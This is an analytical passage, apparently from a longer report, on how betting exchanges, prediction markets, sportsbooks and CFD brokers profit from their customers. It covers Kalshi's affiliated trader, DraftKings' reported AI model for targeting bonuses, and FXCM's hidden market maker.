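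Three years later Betfair raised the top rate to 60 percent. According to Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more*, the new rate applied to customers who had made more than 250,000 pounds over their lifetime, had bet in more than 1,000 markets and had generated little commission relative to their profits. Betfair said that the original charge covered the cost of giving successful customers a platform to profit from, and that the increase would protect smaller players.

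On 6 January 2025 Betfair replaced the Premium Charge with an Expert Fee, based on gross profit over the past 52 weeks instead of a lifetime. Customers who make less than 25,000 pounds pay nothing extra. The rate is 20 percent between 25,000 and 100,000 pounds and 40 percent above that, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025* (2024). The skilled bettor in the example makes 10,000 pounds before commission, so he would not pay the fee unless he raised his stakes. Betfair said the change would lower fees for 80 percent of players and end additional fees for half.

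These charges would make sense if winners drain money that would otherwise generate commission. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Betfair has market power. Professional bettors want to place large bets without moving the odds, and no other exchange is nearly as liquid, so Betfair can charge them a lot before they leave. Whelan notes that Betfair's competitors have no such charges and that many successful gamblers stay anyway. The two explanations may well both be right, and the published figures can't distinguish between them.

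An exchange also needs some of its winners, because many of them post the offers that other customers accept. Cobb reported that in 2008 rivals hoped to pick up these customers. By the time Betfair announced the Expert Fee, the average amount bet on the winner of a British horse race had fallen every year since 2016. Racing Post mentions financial checks on large bettors as one possible reason. Betfair's managing director, Richard Hayward, described the new fee as the first of several improvements and said others would help build liquidity.

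A winner who pays Betfair 40 percent of his profit is still much better off than one whom a bookmaker limits to 1 percent of the normal stake, because he can bet as much as other customers will accept.

### Prediction markets that trade with their own customers

Prediction markets work much like betting exchanges, except that customers trade contracts instead of backing and laying. A contract typically pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If one customer pays 60 cents for "yes" and another pays 40 cents for "no", the exchange holds the dollar and gives it to whoever is right.

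Kalshi, one of the largest American prediction markets, opened in 2021. Its customers traded $5.82 billion in November 2025, about $5.17 billion of it on sports (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*). Kalshi's co-founder has said that the company "doesn't win when our customers lose"; *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Kalshi Illegally Runs Online Sports Betting Platform* quotes the line from a complaint against the company.

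Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange as a market maker. If it offers to buy a contract at 50 cents and sell it at 52, and the true chance of the event is 51 percent, it makes an average of 1 cent per contract whether the customer buys or sells. Kalshi Trading is the customer's counterparty, so the customer loses that cent on average.

Market making can easily lose money, though. If a customer learns of an injury that lowers a contract's chance of paying out to 40 percent, and sells at 50 cents before Kalshi Trading reacts, Kalshi Trading loses 10 cents. It then needs ten ordinary trades to recover the loss. Bookmakers complain about the same problem, which is called adverse selection.

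In November 2025, customers filed a class action in New York, arguing that people on Kalshi "also bet against the House". According to Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Hit With Nationwide Class Action Over Illegal Sports Betting*, the suit alleges that Kalshi's subsidiaries and hedge-fund partners "bet against consumers when their bets stray from Kalshi's internal projected odds". One of these partners is Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm that O'Boyle describes as probably the largest outside market maker on Kalshi.

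Other plaintiffs have made similar complaints. *Josephson v. Kalshi complaint* (2025), on behalf of users in Illinois, alleges that market makers get lower fees, different position limits and better access in exchange for providing liquidity. *Hallman v. Kalshi complaint* (2026) seeks to recover billions of dollars in wagers. *Roberts v. Kalshi complaint* (2026), from Kentucky, names Susquehanna and Kalshi Trading as defendants. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) has brought a separate case that also names Kalshi Trading.

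Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of Kalshi, called the November lawsuit "baseless" and accused a competitor of paying social media accounts to spread it. She said affiliated traders are common on financial exchanges, especially for new products, and that Kalshi Trading is a separate team with no preferential access. She also said the team was not profitable and accounted for less than 6 percent of market-making volume in sports that month. O'Boyle calculates that 6 percent would be about $310 million.

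If that figure is right, Kalshi is very different from a bookmaker. A bookmaker gets all of every 100 dollars its customers lose, while Kalshi Trading gets less than 6 dollars of every 100 that takers lose to makers on Kalshi's sports markets, assuming it does about as well as the average maker. Anyone who dislikes Kalshi Trading's prices can also post a better one.

However, the figure comes from the company and covers one month of sports. O'Boyle points out that Kalshi Trading may have a larger share of less popular markets, where fewer outsiders make offers. Lopes Lara didn't say whether "not profitable" referred to the trades alone or included costs such as salaries. Official filings list profit as the operation's purpose. Kalshi could also benefit from a trading arm that breaks even, because more offers attract more trades and the exchange collects fees on those trades.

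Whether Kalshi treats its own trader like everyone else matters more to customers. An exchange knows who its customers are, how they have done in the past and which orders are waiting. An affiliate with access to this information could avoid skilled customers and seek out the others, much as a bookmaker does with stake factors. The complaints and Lopes Lara's reply are partly about different comparisons, since Kalshi Trading may have no advantage over Susquehanna while both have advantages over someone betting from a phone.

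Recent court rulings have mostly concerned whether states can treat sports contracts as gambling. A federal judge in Chicago found that Kalshi's championship contracts are probably swaps, a kind of derivative that federal law covers, and that Illinois probably can't require a licence for them, according to Tupikova's *Federal Judge Blocks Illinois Licensing of Kalshi's Sports Contracts* (2026). ReadWrite's *CFTC loses second bid to shield Kalshi* (2026) reported in November that two federal judges in New York have declined to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling case. Who regulates the contracts will affect which consumer protections apply, but it doesn't settle whether Kalshi's customers are betting against the house.

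### What the federal regulator has proposed

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has supported Kalshi against New York but has been warier of in-house traders. In June 2023 its staff asked for comments on exchanges with affiliated trading firms (CFTC, 2023), and on 30 July 2026 the agency proposed rules for them.

Existing rules generally allow these affiliations. They require exchanges to manage conflicts of interest but say little about how, and exchanges can drop their voluntary safeguards at any time. The new rules would ban an exchange's affiliates from trading on it for their own profit, with an exception for genuine market makers that meet certain conditions. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main ones:

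- The exchange must fill the affiliate's orders last at every price. If Kalshi Trading and a customer both offer to sell at 52 cents, the customer sells first even if she posted her offer later.
- The affiliate must continuously offer both to buy and to sell, within limits on the gap between the two prices, and may not bet on which way a price will move.
- An outside firm must monitor the affiliate's finances and the exchange's handling of conflicts, and certify every year that they meet the conditions.
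- Customers must receive notice of the affiliate before they place orders in each session.

The exchange and the affiliate would also need separate offices and, apart from administrative staff, separate employees. The exchange could not give its affiliate private information about other customers. If it offered the affiliate any incentives, it would have to offer them to outside firms on terms at least as good.

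Levitt found that bookmakers set prices against the side customers favour. An affiliate that must quote both sides within a narrow gap has much less room to do this. Going last in the queue would probably also make its trades less profitable. It would often trade only when a large order had used up everyone else's offers, and large orders are more likely to come from well-informed traders.

The proposal could still change substantially. It lists 77 questions for comment, including whether to ban these arrangements outright or regulate them more lightly, and the comment period ran until 5 October 2026. The ban would cover designated contract markets, the exchanges open to ordinary customers, but not swap execution facilities, which serve larger traders. The conditions for affiliates wouldn't apply to independent market makers such as Susquehanna, whose profits from customers' mistakes don't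 go to the exchange.

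## DraftKings and the use of AI to predict customers' losses

A bookmaker earns more from customers who lose more, unlike a betting exchange, which earns its commission whichever customer wins. DraftKings, one of the largest American bookmakers, reportedly built an AI model to find the customers whose losses would rise most if they received a bonus.

The model covered the company's online casino, where losses are easier to predict than in sports betting. If a slot machine pays back an average of 95 cents of every dollar, a customer who bets 1,000 dollars on it loses 50 on average, regardless of skill. Predicting a customer's losses therefore mostly means predicting how much he will play. DraftKings makes a third of its revenue from casino games such as blackjack and digital slots, although it offers them in only a fraction of the places where it operates, according to Defector's *The Gambling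 Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026).

### What the New York Times reported

The New York Times published its investigation on 19 September 2026, relying heavily on former employees who spoke on the record. Defector quotes their accounts at length. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, said that data scientists had trained the casino model on past records and that his job was to test it on real customers. Every week the model used each user's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". DraftKings marked users with below-average scores to receive fewer incentives. Butts described the core question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, he said, "open the floodgates".

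According to Tupikova's summary of the *NYT* (2026) investigation, the model dates from 2023 and ranked casino players by how much it predicted they would lose per promotion, and the top scorers received a disproportionate share of the bonuses.

In a job advertisement for its Predictive Customer Modeling team, DraftKings sought an analyst to build models that "forecast customer behavior and drive revenue outcomes". The work included "optimizing promotional impact". The advertisement doesn't mention losses, but a casino's revenue is what its customers lose, less what it gives back in bonuses, so a model that forecasts revenue also roughly forecasts losses.

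### How such a model works

DraftKings' formula is not public, but marketers have a standard technique for this kind of problem, called uplift modelling. For each customer, the model estimates the expected loss without a bonus (L₀) and with one (L₁). If the bonus costs the casino c, sending it pays when

L₁ − L₀ > c.

Here is an invented example with four customers and a bonus that costs the casino 20 dollars:

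| Customer | Loss without bonus | Loss with bonus | Extra loss | Casino's gain from sending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who plays the same amount every week | $200 | $205 | $5 | −$15 |
| Ben, who plays now and then | $10 | $18 | $8 | −$12 |
| Carl, who stopped playing last month | $0 | $60 | $60 | $40 |
| Dan, who keeps playing to win back his losses | $300 | $450 | $150 | $130 |

The casino earns the most, an extra 170 dollars, by sending the bonus only to Carl and Dan. If it picked the two biggest losers, Ann and Dan, it would earn an extra 115 dollars, because Ann would have lost nearly as much without the bonus. The average extra loss in the table is about 56 dollars, so the rule that Butts described would also mark Ann and Ben for fewer incentives.

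The difference is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what Dan would have done that week without the bonus. A casino can estimate it with an experiment. Suppose it sends the bonus to a random half of 1,000 similar customers. If those 500 lose an average of 80 dollars each and the others lose 50, the bonus raises losses by 30 dollars per customer and earns the casino 10 dollars of that after the cost of the bonus. Old records are less reliable because a casino that has always given bonuses to its heaviest players will find that people with bonuses lose more, even if the bonuses have no effect.

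### Why the ranking can select people with gambling problems

The gap between L₁ and L₀ is likely to be large for people who find it hard to stop once they start, or who bet more to recover their losses, even though the formula doesn't refer to addiction.

Suppose a casino has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom have a gambling problem. A bonus pays for itself with 30 of those 50 and with 95 of the other 950. (These numbers are invented too.) The model then selects those 125 people, 24 percent of whom have a gambling problem, compared with 5 percent of all customers. If the bonus raises losses by an average of $150 among the 30 and $40 among the 95, more than half of the extra money comes from people with a gambling problem.

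The real proportions at DraftKings could be quite different. But *Sensible sports betting* (2026), by the American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, points out that a small share of heavy bettors generates most of the industry's profit. Some of them can afford their betting and enjoy it, so this concentration of profit doesn't measure addiction. It does mean that a company looking for extra revenue will find most of it in a small group, which probably includes many of the people whose betting has got them into trouble.

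Heidhues and Kőszegi's bank faced a similar ambiguity, since it mattered whether the bank had learned its customers' tastes or their mistakes. Carl may have stopped playing because he was busy, and the bonus could then be a pleasant surprise. Or he may have been trying to quit. The model treats his extra 60 dollars the same way in both cases, but the bonus is probably extraction only if he was trying to quit.

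According to Defector, CBS News reported the day after the Times story that a former FanDuel employee said the company had used customer data to target people taking a break from gambling. He also said that FanDuel didn't cut off problem gamblers.

### The harm model that DraftKings shelved

A casino could keep its promotions model and still withhold bonuses from people who show signs of a gambling problem. Two former DraftKings employees told the Times that they had raised concerns about exploiting problem gamblers and that the company told them not to put protections in place.

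Other employees had worked on a model that used customer data to predict who might develop a gambling problem. One of them, Jake Shannin, said even simple rules could do better than guessing which customers would need an intervention. In early 2025 the team was about to present the model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. According to two former employees, DraftKings also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

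Kalani confirmed that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling, which makes this the best-established part of the story. She said they decided against it because "it wasn't evidence-based", and she called the existing system a "better methodology".

She may be right about the evidence. A company can see which customers ban themselves from the site or ask for help, but not which ones are secretly in debt, so a model trained on the visible cases may miss many of the others. A model can also be better than guessing and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If it correctly flags 35 of the 50 customers with a gambling problem and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, only 27 percent of the people it flags have a problem, and closing all their accounts would be unfair to the rest.

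But the casino could do something milder, such as not sending flagged customers bonuses, and the 95 who were wrongly flagged would lose very little. A promotions model makes plenty of mistakes too, and the casino uses it because it is right often enough to make money. The only apparent reason to hold a harm model to a much higher standard before it can stop a bonus is that stopping the bonus costs the casino money.

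The journalist Jake Pearson tested DraftKings' existing safeguards by copying a problem gambler's betting patterns until he had lost 10,000 dollars. Pearson and Alcantara (2026) describe the result in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, published by the nonprofit news site ProPublica. Pearson had been betting for about a week when he lost 1,800 dollars on basketball in one night. The next day, DraftKings sent him an email with the subject line "Welcome to the DraftKings VIP Showcase". His first responsible-gambling prompt came after he had lost thousands of dollars, and DraftKings sent it because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting.

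One account can't show how often DraftKings treats real problem gamblers this way. It also doesn't show that an AI model chose Pearson, since a simple rule based on the amount lost or staked would have picked him out too. But Pearson was trying to look like a problem gambler, so the result casts some doubt on DraftKings' claim that its existing system works better than prediction. The Massachusetts data on limits also suggest that VIP treatment goes disproportionately to customers whose bets show no sign of skill.

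### The letters to FanDuel

Members of Congress had started asking about VIP programmes before the Times story. They first questioned FanDuel, which in 2024 had sent a VIP customer a video featuring the baseball star Bryce Harper, who has no affiliation with the company. On 10 August 2026, three Democrats sent eight questions to FanDuel's chief executive, Christian Genetski (Blumenthal, Tonko and Foushee, 2026). They asked whether FanDuel trains VIP managers to build personal relationships with clients to encourage more gambling, how it identifies "potentially problematic behaviors", and whether it would suspend or end the programme.

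FanDuel replied four days later. Its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) said the company shared the lawmakers' interest in customer protection and was committed to being transparent. The five-page letter left some of the questions unanswered, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Answers Some Of The Questions Posed By Congress*. The lawmakers then sent the eight questions again, word for word, with a deadline of 17 September. According to Legal Sports Report's *Congress Demands ‘Real Answers’ From FanDuel, Reiterates VIP Questions*, they complained that FanDuel had given no specifics on how it vets and monitors VIPs.

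In October the lawmakers asked FanDuel for copies of every personalised video of an athlete or entertainer it had sent to VIPs, about 30 in all, according to Tupikova's *Lawmakers Demand FanDuel Hand Over the 30 Celebrity Videos* (2026). Later that month they extended the inquiry to DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics, Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Tupikova's *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, which can also profit from courting their heaviest users.

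### DraftKings' defence

DraftKings answered the lawmakers in early November. It denied targeting people who are likely to lose, but withheld figures on customers' losses and the revenue they bring in (Tupikova, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*, 2026). The company also described its safeguards, its checks on VIP hosts and its limits on its own use of AI (Mitic, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*, 2026).

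The denial and the former employees' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A model that selects people by how they respond to a bonus doesn't select them simply for losing. In the invented example, Ann loses 200 dollars a week and gets no bonus, while Carl loses nothing and gets one. DraftKings could truthfully say that it doesn't target losing customers and still send its bonuses to the people whose losses will rise most. The figures it withheld could help settle this. The share of bonuses that goes to customers who later ban themselves from gambling would be especially useful.

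Kalani had earlier defended these tools in the Times as no different from other companies' marketing. The comparison has some merit. A supermarket sends coupons to people who will spend more because of them and doesn't spend money on those who would have come anyway. She added that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. This seems right for Ben, who plays now and then, but is much less convincing for Dan, whom the model targets more.

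Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, told CBS that there are few problem gamblers and that FanDuel offers tools for setting betting and deposit limits. Even if both claims are true, they don't answer the complaint. In the example above, people with a gambling problem were 5 percent of customers but accounted for more than half of the extra losses. Voluntary limits help only those who recognise their problem and act on it.

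### The lawsuits

At the end of September, less than two weeks after the Times story, a bettor filed a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then sends them promotions to get them to bet more, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. The allegation that DraftKings looked for vulnerable people goes further than the former employees' account. They said that the company used the model to find people who would lose more in response to a promotion, and that it declined to add protections. If the case reaches the stage where both sides must hand over documents, it may reveal what the model predicted and who received the bonuses.

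Two older lawsuits make broader claims. One is the city of Baltimore's case against DraftKings and FanDuel, which reached federal court in May 2025. It alleges that the companies attract people with "bonus bets" and then use promotions and product design to get them hooked. One of its examples is a DraftKings offer of $150 in bonus bets, but the offer went to new users in general, so it is weak evidence that the company predicts individual losses.

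In March 2026 the nonprofit Public Health Advocacy Institute sued both companies on behalf of Thompson, a VIP customer. According to the lawsuit, he had planned to end his life rather than tell his family how much he had lost (The Inquirer, 2026). The case concerns perks and the people who hand them out, so the companies' conduct could be harmful even if AI played no part in choosing him.

### What regulators could do

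ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that Massachusetts is investigating DraftKings' use of AI in promotions, that Maine is monitoring it, and that the company denies wrongdoing. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Louisiana is looking into how betting companies entice customers, after a state gambling official called ProPublica's findings "very troubling". It also reports that Ohio has proposed limiting when apps can send advertisements to people who have opted into responsible-gambling tools.

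The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants governments to go much further and ban all advertising based on data about people's behaviour. Nishar (2026) restates this position in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*.

A ban on personalised promotions may protect problem gamblers less than expected. If the casino in the first example had to treat everyone alike, it could send the bonus to all four customers. That would cost 80 dollars and raise their losses by 223 dollars, so the casino would gain 143 dollars instead of 170. Dan and Carl would still get their bonuses. The ban would help them only if enough customers were like Ann and Ben to make a general bonus unprofitable, or if the casino responded by offering smaller bonuses.

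Ohio's approach would protect Dan if he had opted into the tools, but he may well not have. Otherwise, someone would have to notice that he is in trouble, which the shelved model was supposed to do. A rule against all use of AI on customer data could therefore remove a useful protection along with the harmful promotions. A better rule would let companies predict harm but forbid them to send bonuses to the people they flag. Regulators would have to check the predictions, though, because a casino that loses money whenever it flags someone has a reason to flag as few people as possible.

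### Betting assistants and who pays them

An AI betting assistant recommends bets, compares odds or answers questions about teams and players. A bookmaker that owns one is on the other side of the user's bets. The owner of an independent assistant can be in nearly the same position if it earns its money as an affiliate, paid by bookmakers for sending them customers.

Affiliate contracts usually pay either a flat fee for each new customer or a share of the bookmaker's revenue from that customer, which is a share of her losses. Suppose a user stakes 20,000 dollars a year at an average loss of 4.5 percent, and the assistant gets 30 percent of what she loses. She loses 900 dollars and the assistant earns 270. If it helped her find better odds and cut her loss to 2 percent, she would save 500 dollars and the assistant's income would fall to 120. If she won more than she lost, it would earn nothing,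 and under some contracts the bookmaker would deduct her winnings from the affiliate's later payments.

The assistant can also earn more by changing how she bets. Take four even tennis matches with odds of 1.91 on each player. If she splits 100 dollars equally between four separate bets, she loses 4.50 dollars on average, of which the assistant gets 1.35. If she puts the 100 dollars on a parlay, a single bet that pays only if all four picks win, the bookmaker's margin compounds. A winning parlay returns about 13 times her stake, but she wins only one time in 16, so she loses 16.80 dollars on average and the assistant gets about 5 dollars. She may think the chance of a big win is worth the larger average loss. But an assistant with this contract earns almost four times as much by suggesting the parlay, and she can't easily tell whether the extra money influenced the suggestion.

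With a flat fee for each new customer, the assistant has no stake in her losses after she signs up. If the fee is 200 dollars, it earns 600 dollars when she opens accounts with three bookmakers. Recommending all three could even be good advice, because having several accounts lets her choose the best odds. The conflict is over which bookmakers to recommend, since those that pay the assistant may not offer the best odds.

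A subscription may be better, because the user pays and can cancel, but she has to know whether the advice works, and that takes a long time to learn from betting results. If 1,000 subscribers follow worthless tips at odds of 1.91, each on different matches, about 310 of them will be in profit after 100 bets and may credit the assistant.

Good tips can also end up being worth less than they cost. With an advantage of 2 percent, a subscriber must bet 1,500 dollars a month to cover a fee of 30 dollars. If she has been betting the maximum and her bookmaker notices and cuts her stake factor to 10 percent, she can bet only 150 dollars a month, and her expected gain before the fee falls to 3 dollars a month. The better the assistant is at beating bookmakers, the sooner this is likely to happen, unless she can move her bets to an exchange.

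The most useful advice for most users would probably be to bet less. A provider paid from users' losses would lose income by giving that advice, and one paid by subscription might lose the customer. The subscription still has a clear advantage, because the provider earns nothing extra when a subscriber doubles her stakes or switches to parlays.

An AI provider can charge a user a monthly fee and also receive a share of her losses from a bookmaker, so the fee doesn't prove that the provider is independent. A notice that the provider "may earn a commission" doesn't help much either, because it could describe a flat fee or a share of losses. The user would need to know which bookmakers pay the provider and whether it earns more when she loses.

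## Brokers that take the other side of their clients' trades

A casino always takes the other side of its customers' bets, but some brokers can choose, for each trade, whether to take the other side themselves or pass the trade to another party.

Many of these brokers sell contracts for difference (CFDs), in which a client and a broker agree that one will pay the other the change in an asset's price between the start and end of the contract. The client can bet on a share, a stock index or a commodity without owning it. The client deposits only a small part of the position's value, so small price changes can bring large gains or losses. Retail currency trading works in much the same way. A client might buy euros from the broker with dollars and later sell them back.

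### One trade in the A-book and the B-book

Suppose a stock index stands at 8,000, and the broker sells at 8,001 and buys at 7,999. A client puts down a deposit of 4,000 pounds and bets 10 pounds per point that the index will rise. If the index falls by 50 points, or 0.6 percent, he closes the bet at 7,949 and loses 520 pounds, which is 13 percent of his deposit. If it rises by 50 points, he closes the bet at 8,049 and makes 480 pounds.

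The broker can keep the other side of this trade, which the industry calls putting it in the B-book. Or it can hedge by making the same trade in the wider market, which is called putting it in the A-book. If the market's own prices are 8,000.5 and 7,999.5, hedging uses up half of what the broker earns from its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices.

| | Client | Broker, B-book | Broker, A-book |
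|---|---|---|---|
| Index falls 50 points | −£520 | +£520 | +£10 |
| Index rises 50 points | +£480 | −£480 | +£10 |

If the client is guessing, the broker makes an average of 20 pounds by keeping the trade and 10 pounds by hedging it. If the client is right more than 51 percent of the time, hedging earns more, and above 52 percent, keeping the trade loses money on average.

But a broker can keep trades without betting against its clients. If a second client bets 10 pounds per point that the index will fall, the broker can keep both trades and make 40 pounds whichever way the index moves. A broker with many clients can therefore earn mostly from the spread even if it hedges very little.

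### How brokers sort their clients

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Learning Predict Risky Retail Investors?*, studied a large British firm that sells CFDs and asked to remain anonymous. The firm hedged the trades of any client who had made a return of more than 5 percent on their last 20 trades, so a single trade could change whether the firm hedged a client.

A broker can tell little about a client's skill from 20 trades. In the example above, a client would have to win 15 of 20 trades to make more than 5 percent on his deposits. Someone who guesses has a 2 percent chance of doing this, and someone who is right 55 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance. If 50 of 1,000 clients are that skilled and the rest guess, the rule picks out about 3 of the skilled clients and 20 of the guessers.

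The researchers trained a neural network to do better, using 30 million trades by 25,000 clients between 2003 and 2014. It predicted whether a client would earn a return of more than 5 percent over roughly the client's next hundred trades. About 6 percent of trades came from such clients. The network used close to 100 facts about each client, including age, postcode, salary group and recent results. Some measured discipline, because the firm's dealers believed that good traders set limits on their losses and stick to a strategy. Others measured whether the client sold winning positions quickly and held on to losing ones, a common mistake called the disposition effect.

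The network identified 63 percent of the trades that the firm should have hedged, while a standard method called a random forest identified 29 percent. Hedging based on the network's predictions would have earned the firm an average of 121.67 pounds per trade, compared with 88.28 pounds under its own rule. Three other rules that the researchers based on financial theory did worse than never hedging.

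The reported profits are hard to believe, though the ranking of the methods is more credible. At 121.67 pounds each, 30 million trades would have earned the firm about 3.7 billion pounds, or 146,000 pounds per client. The researchers also tested the network by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data, instead of training it on earlier years and testing it on later ones, so prediction may have looked easier than it would be in practice.

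A broker can also decide trade by trade whether to take the other side. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) defines a trade as toxic if the client could close it at a profit within a set time, such as 30 seconds. The paper uses 462,023 euro-dollar trades made by six clients of LMAX Broker between June and October 2022.

In their model, the broker quotes market prices, earns half the spread if it keeps a trade, and loses a larger amount if the trade turns out to be toxic. Ignoring the risk of building up a large position, it should keep the trade when

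probability that the trade is toxic < half the spread ÷ price move if toxic.

If half the spread is 1 point and a toxic trade moves the price by 5, the broker should keep trades that have less than a 20 percent chance of being toxic.

Toxic trades don't have to come from skilled clients. If prices move at random, the chance that a trade becomes profitable within G seconds is

2 × [1 − Φ(s / (σ√G))],

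where s is the spread, σ measures how much the price moves in a second, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the spread equals the typical price move over ten seconds, 32 percent of trades become profitable within ten seconds and 62 percent within forty. The actual shares were 38 and 63 percent, so many of the "toxic" trades may simply have been lucky.

The researchers' method, PULSE, trains a neural network on 183 measures of the market and the client, then updates it after each trade in less than a millisecond. At every time horizon, PULSE was better than three simpler methods at telling toxic trades from harmless ones, and in simulations it earned the broker the most. One of the simpler methods represented the common practice of labelling clients instead of trades. It used only the average share of toxic trades so far, and did about as well as chance. But PULSE did much worse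 when the researchers removed data on the client's holdings and recent activity.

The profit comparison has limits. It covers six clients and one currency pair, and it uses whichever cutoff turned out to be most profitable for each method. PULSE also kept learning during the main test, while two of the methods it was compared with did not.

### Why a skilled client can stay

A bookmaker often lowers a skilled customer's stake factor because it can't cheaply pass on his bets, but a broker can often pass on a skilled client's trades cheaply. If the client in the example is right 55 percent of the time, he makes 30,000 pounds over 1,000 trades. The broker loses that amount if it keeps his trades, but makes 10,000 pounds if it hedges them, so it has a reason to let him trade as much as he likes. Cartea and colleagues add that a broker may profit from clients whose trades lose it money, if it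 uses those trades to predict prices.

Hedging doesn't always work this well. Yang and colleagues point out that in some less traded markets, brokers offer a narrower spread than the market itself, so a hedge costs more than the spread brings in. The narrower spread is good for ordinary clients, but the loss on hedging gives the broker a reason to offer a skilled client worse prices or stop serving him. The broker has the same incentive with a client whose advantage lasts only a few seconds, because the price may move before the broker can hedge.

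The broker expects the clients left in the B-book to lose. Yang and colleagues cite a figure that these clients typically bring in 90 percent of a broker's revenue. A model that identifies likely winners also identifies, by elimination, the clients whose continued trading makes the broker the most money. Yang and colleagues used their model only for hedging, and suggest that better hedging could let brokers offer everyone better prices. But a marketing department could use the same predictions much as DraftKings reportedly used its casino model.

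### How many clients lose

In March 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, published figures from national regulators showing that 74 to 89 percent of retail CFD accounts typically lost money. Average losses per client ranged from 1,600 to 29,000 euros (ESMA, 2018).

These figures don't show that brokers cause the losses by trading against clients. In the index example, about 80 percent of people who guess would be behind after 500 trades simply because of the spread, whether the broker hedged their trades or kept them.

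ESMA objected to a built-in conflict of interest in binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on whether a price will rise or fall. Its main concern about CFDs was instead that clients could take positions far larger than their deposits. In May 2018 ESMA banned firms from selling binary options to retail clients and restricted CFDs. The CFD rules capped the size of positions relative to deposits, banned trading incentives such as bonuses, and required each provider to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money over the past 12 months (JD Supra's *First Use of ESMA Temporary Product Intervention Measures* summarises them).

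LeapRate's *ESMA admits* (2018) reports that a smaller share of accounts was profitable in the first month of the cap than in the same month a year earlier. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the cap should mainly reduce the size of people's losses rather than the number of people who lose. A client who bets 5 pounds per point instead of 10 pays half as much in spreads but is just as likely to end up behind.

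The published percentages help people decide whether to trade CFDs at all. They are less useful for judging a broker's conflict of interest, because the share of clients who lose money can be the same at a broker that hedges all its clients' trades as at one that hedges none.

### Where Plus500's revenue comes from

The accounts of Plus500, a CFD broker listed in London, show how much a broker can make from each source. The company separates "customer income" (mostly spreads and overnight charges) from "customer trading performance" (what it gains or loses on clients' positions). The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Plus500's *Preliminary Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), FX News Group's *Plus500 registers 13% Y/Y drop in revenues in 2023* (2024) and Alliance News' *Plus500 revenue grows in 2022 despite lower activity* (2023).

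| | Customer income | Gain from clients' positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 702.8 | 15.9 |
| 2022 | 639.6 | 193.0 |
| 2023 | 600.1 | 74.2 |
| 2024 | 667.6 | 44.0 |
| 2025 | 739.4 | −9.8 |

Over the five years, clients' positions brought in 317 million dollars, about 9 percent of the total. In 2022 they brought in 23 percent of that year's total. In 2025 clients made a small profit on their positions before costs, but they paid far more than that in spreads and charges. The first half of 2026 was similar. AJ Bell's *Plus500 backs guidance as posts record sales after "outstanding" half* gives customer income of 460.8 million dollars and trading income of 441.8 million. The difference implies that clients' positions cost the company 19 million.

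Plus500 expects the contribution from clients' positions to be "broadly neutral over time". So far it has been positive overall but small, so the company, like a broker that charges for every trade, depends much more on how much clients trade than on whether they guess right.

This has not always been easy to see from outside. In its 2017 accounts, Plus500 said it had made no net revenues or losses from market movements in the previous three years. In February 2019 the company called the words "or losses" a drafting error and said clients' successful trades had reduced its 2017 revenue by $103 million (Plus500, 2019). In 2018 it made $172 million from clients' positions, out of revenue of $720.4 million, according to Calcalist's *Plus500's Stock Takes Another Hit on Annual Report Amendment* (2019).

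Plus500 has good reason to keep its clients. In 2025 it earned $3,268 per active customer and spent $1,267 to attract each new one, and customers of more than five years generated about half of its CFD revenue. Many others leave quickly. The company gained 104,902 new customers that year, yet its active customers fell from 254,138 to 242,440. If all the newcomers traded, at least 116,000 of the previous year's customers had stopped trading.

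### FXCM's hidden market maker

FXCM, an American currency broker, told clients that it had no stake in their losses. From about 2007 it offered most of them "No Dealing Desk" trading, in which banks and other outside market makers set the prices and FXCM added a markup. On its website, FXCM promised "No conflict of interest between broker and trader".

The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2017) found that FXCM was taking most of the profit of its largest market maker. In 2009, FXCM had hired a trader to write a program that would trade against its clients, and agreed to let him keep 30 percent of the profit. Its compliance department warned that the arrangement might contradict the company's marketing. The trader then set up his own firm, and FXCM continued to receive about 70 percent of the profit. FXCM also gave the firm an interest-free loan of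 $2 million and about a year of free office space.

The firm nominally paid FXCM a fee of 21 dollars for every million dollars it traded, but both sides had chosen the amount to match 70 percent of the firm's profit. They lowered it to 16 dollars when profits fell, and FXCM described it as "P&L" (profit and loss) on its invoices. The arrangement therefore gave FXCM a stake in who won, which a fee based on volume normally would not. FXCM received about 77 million dollars between 2010 and 2014.

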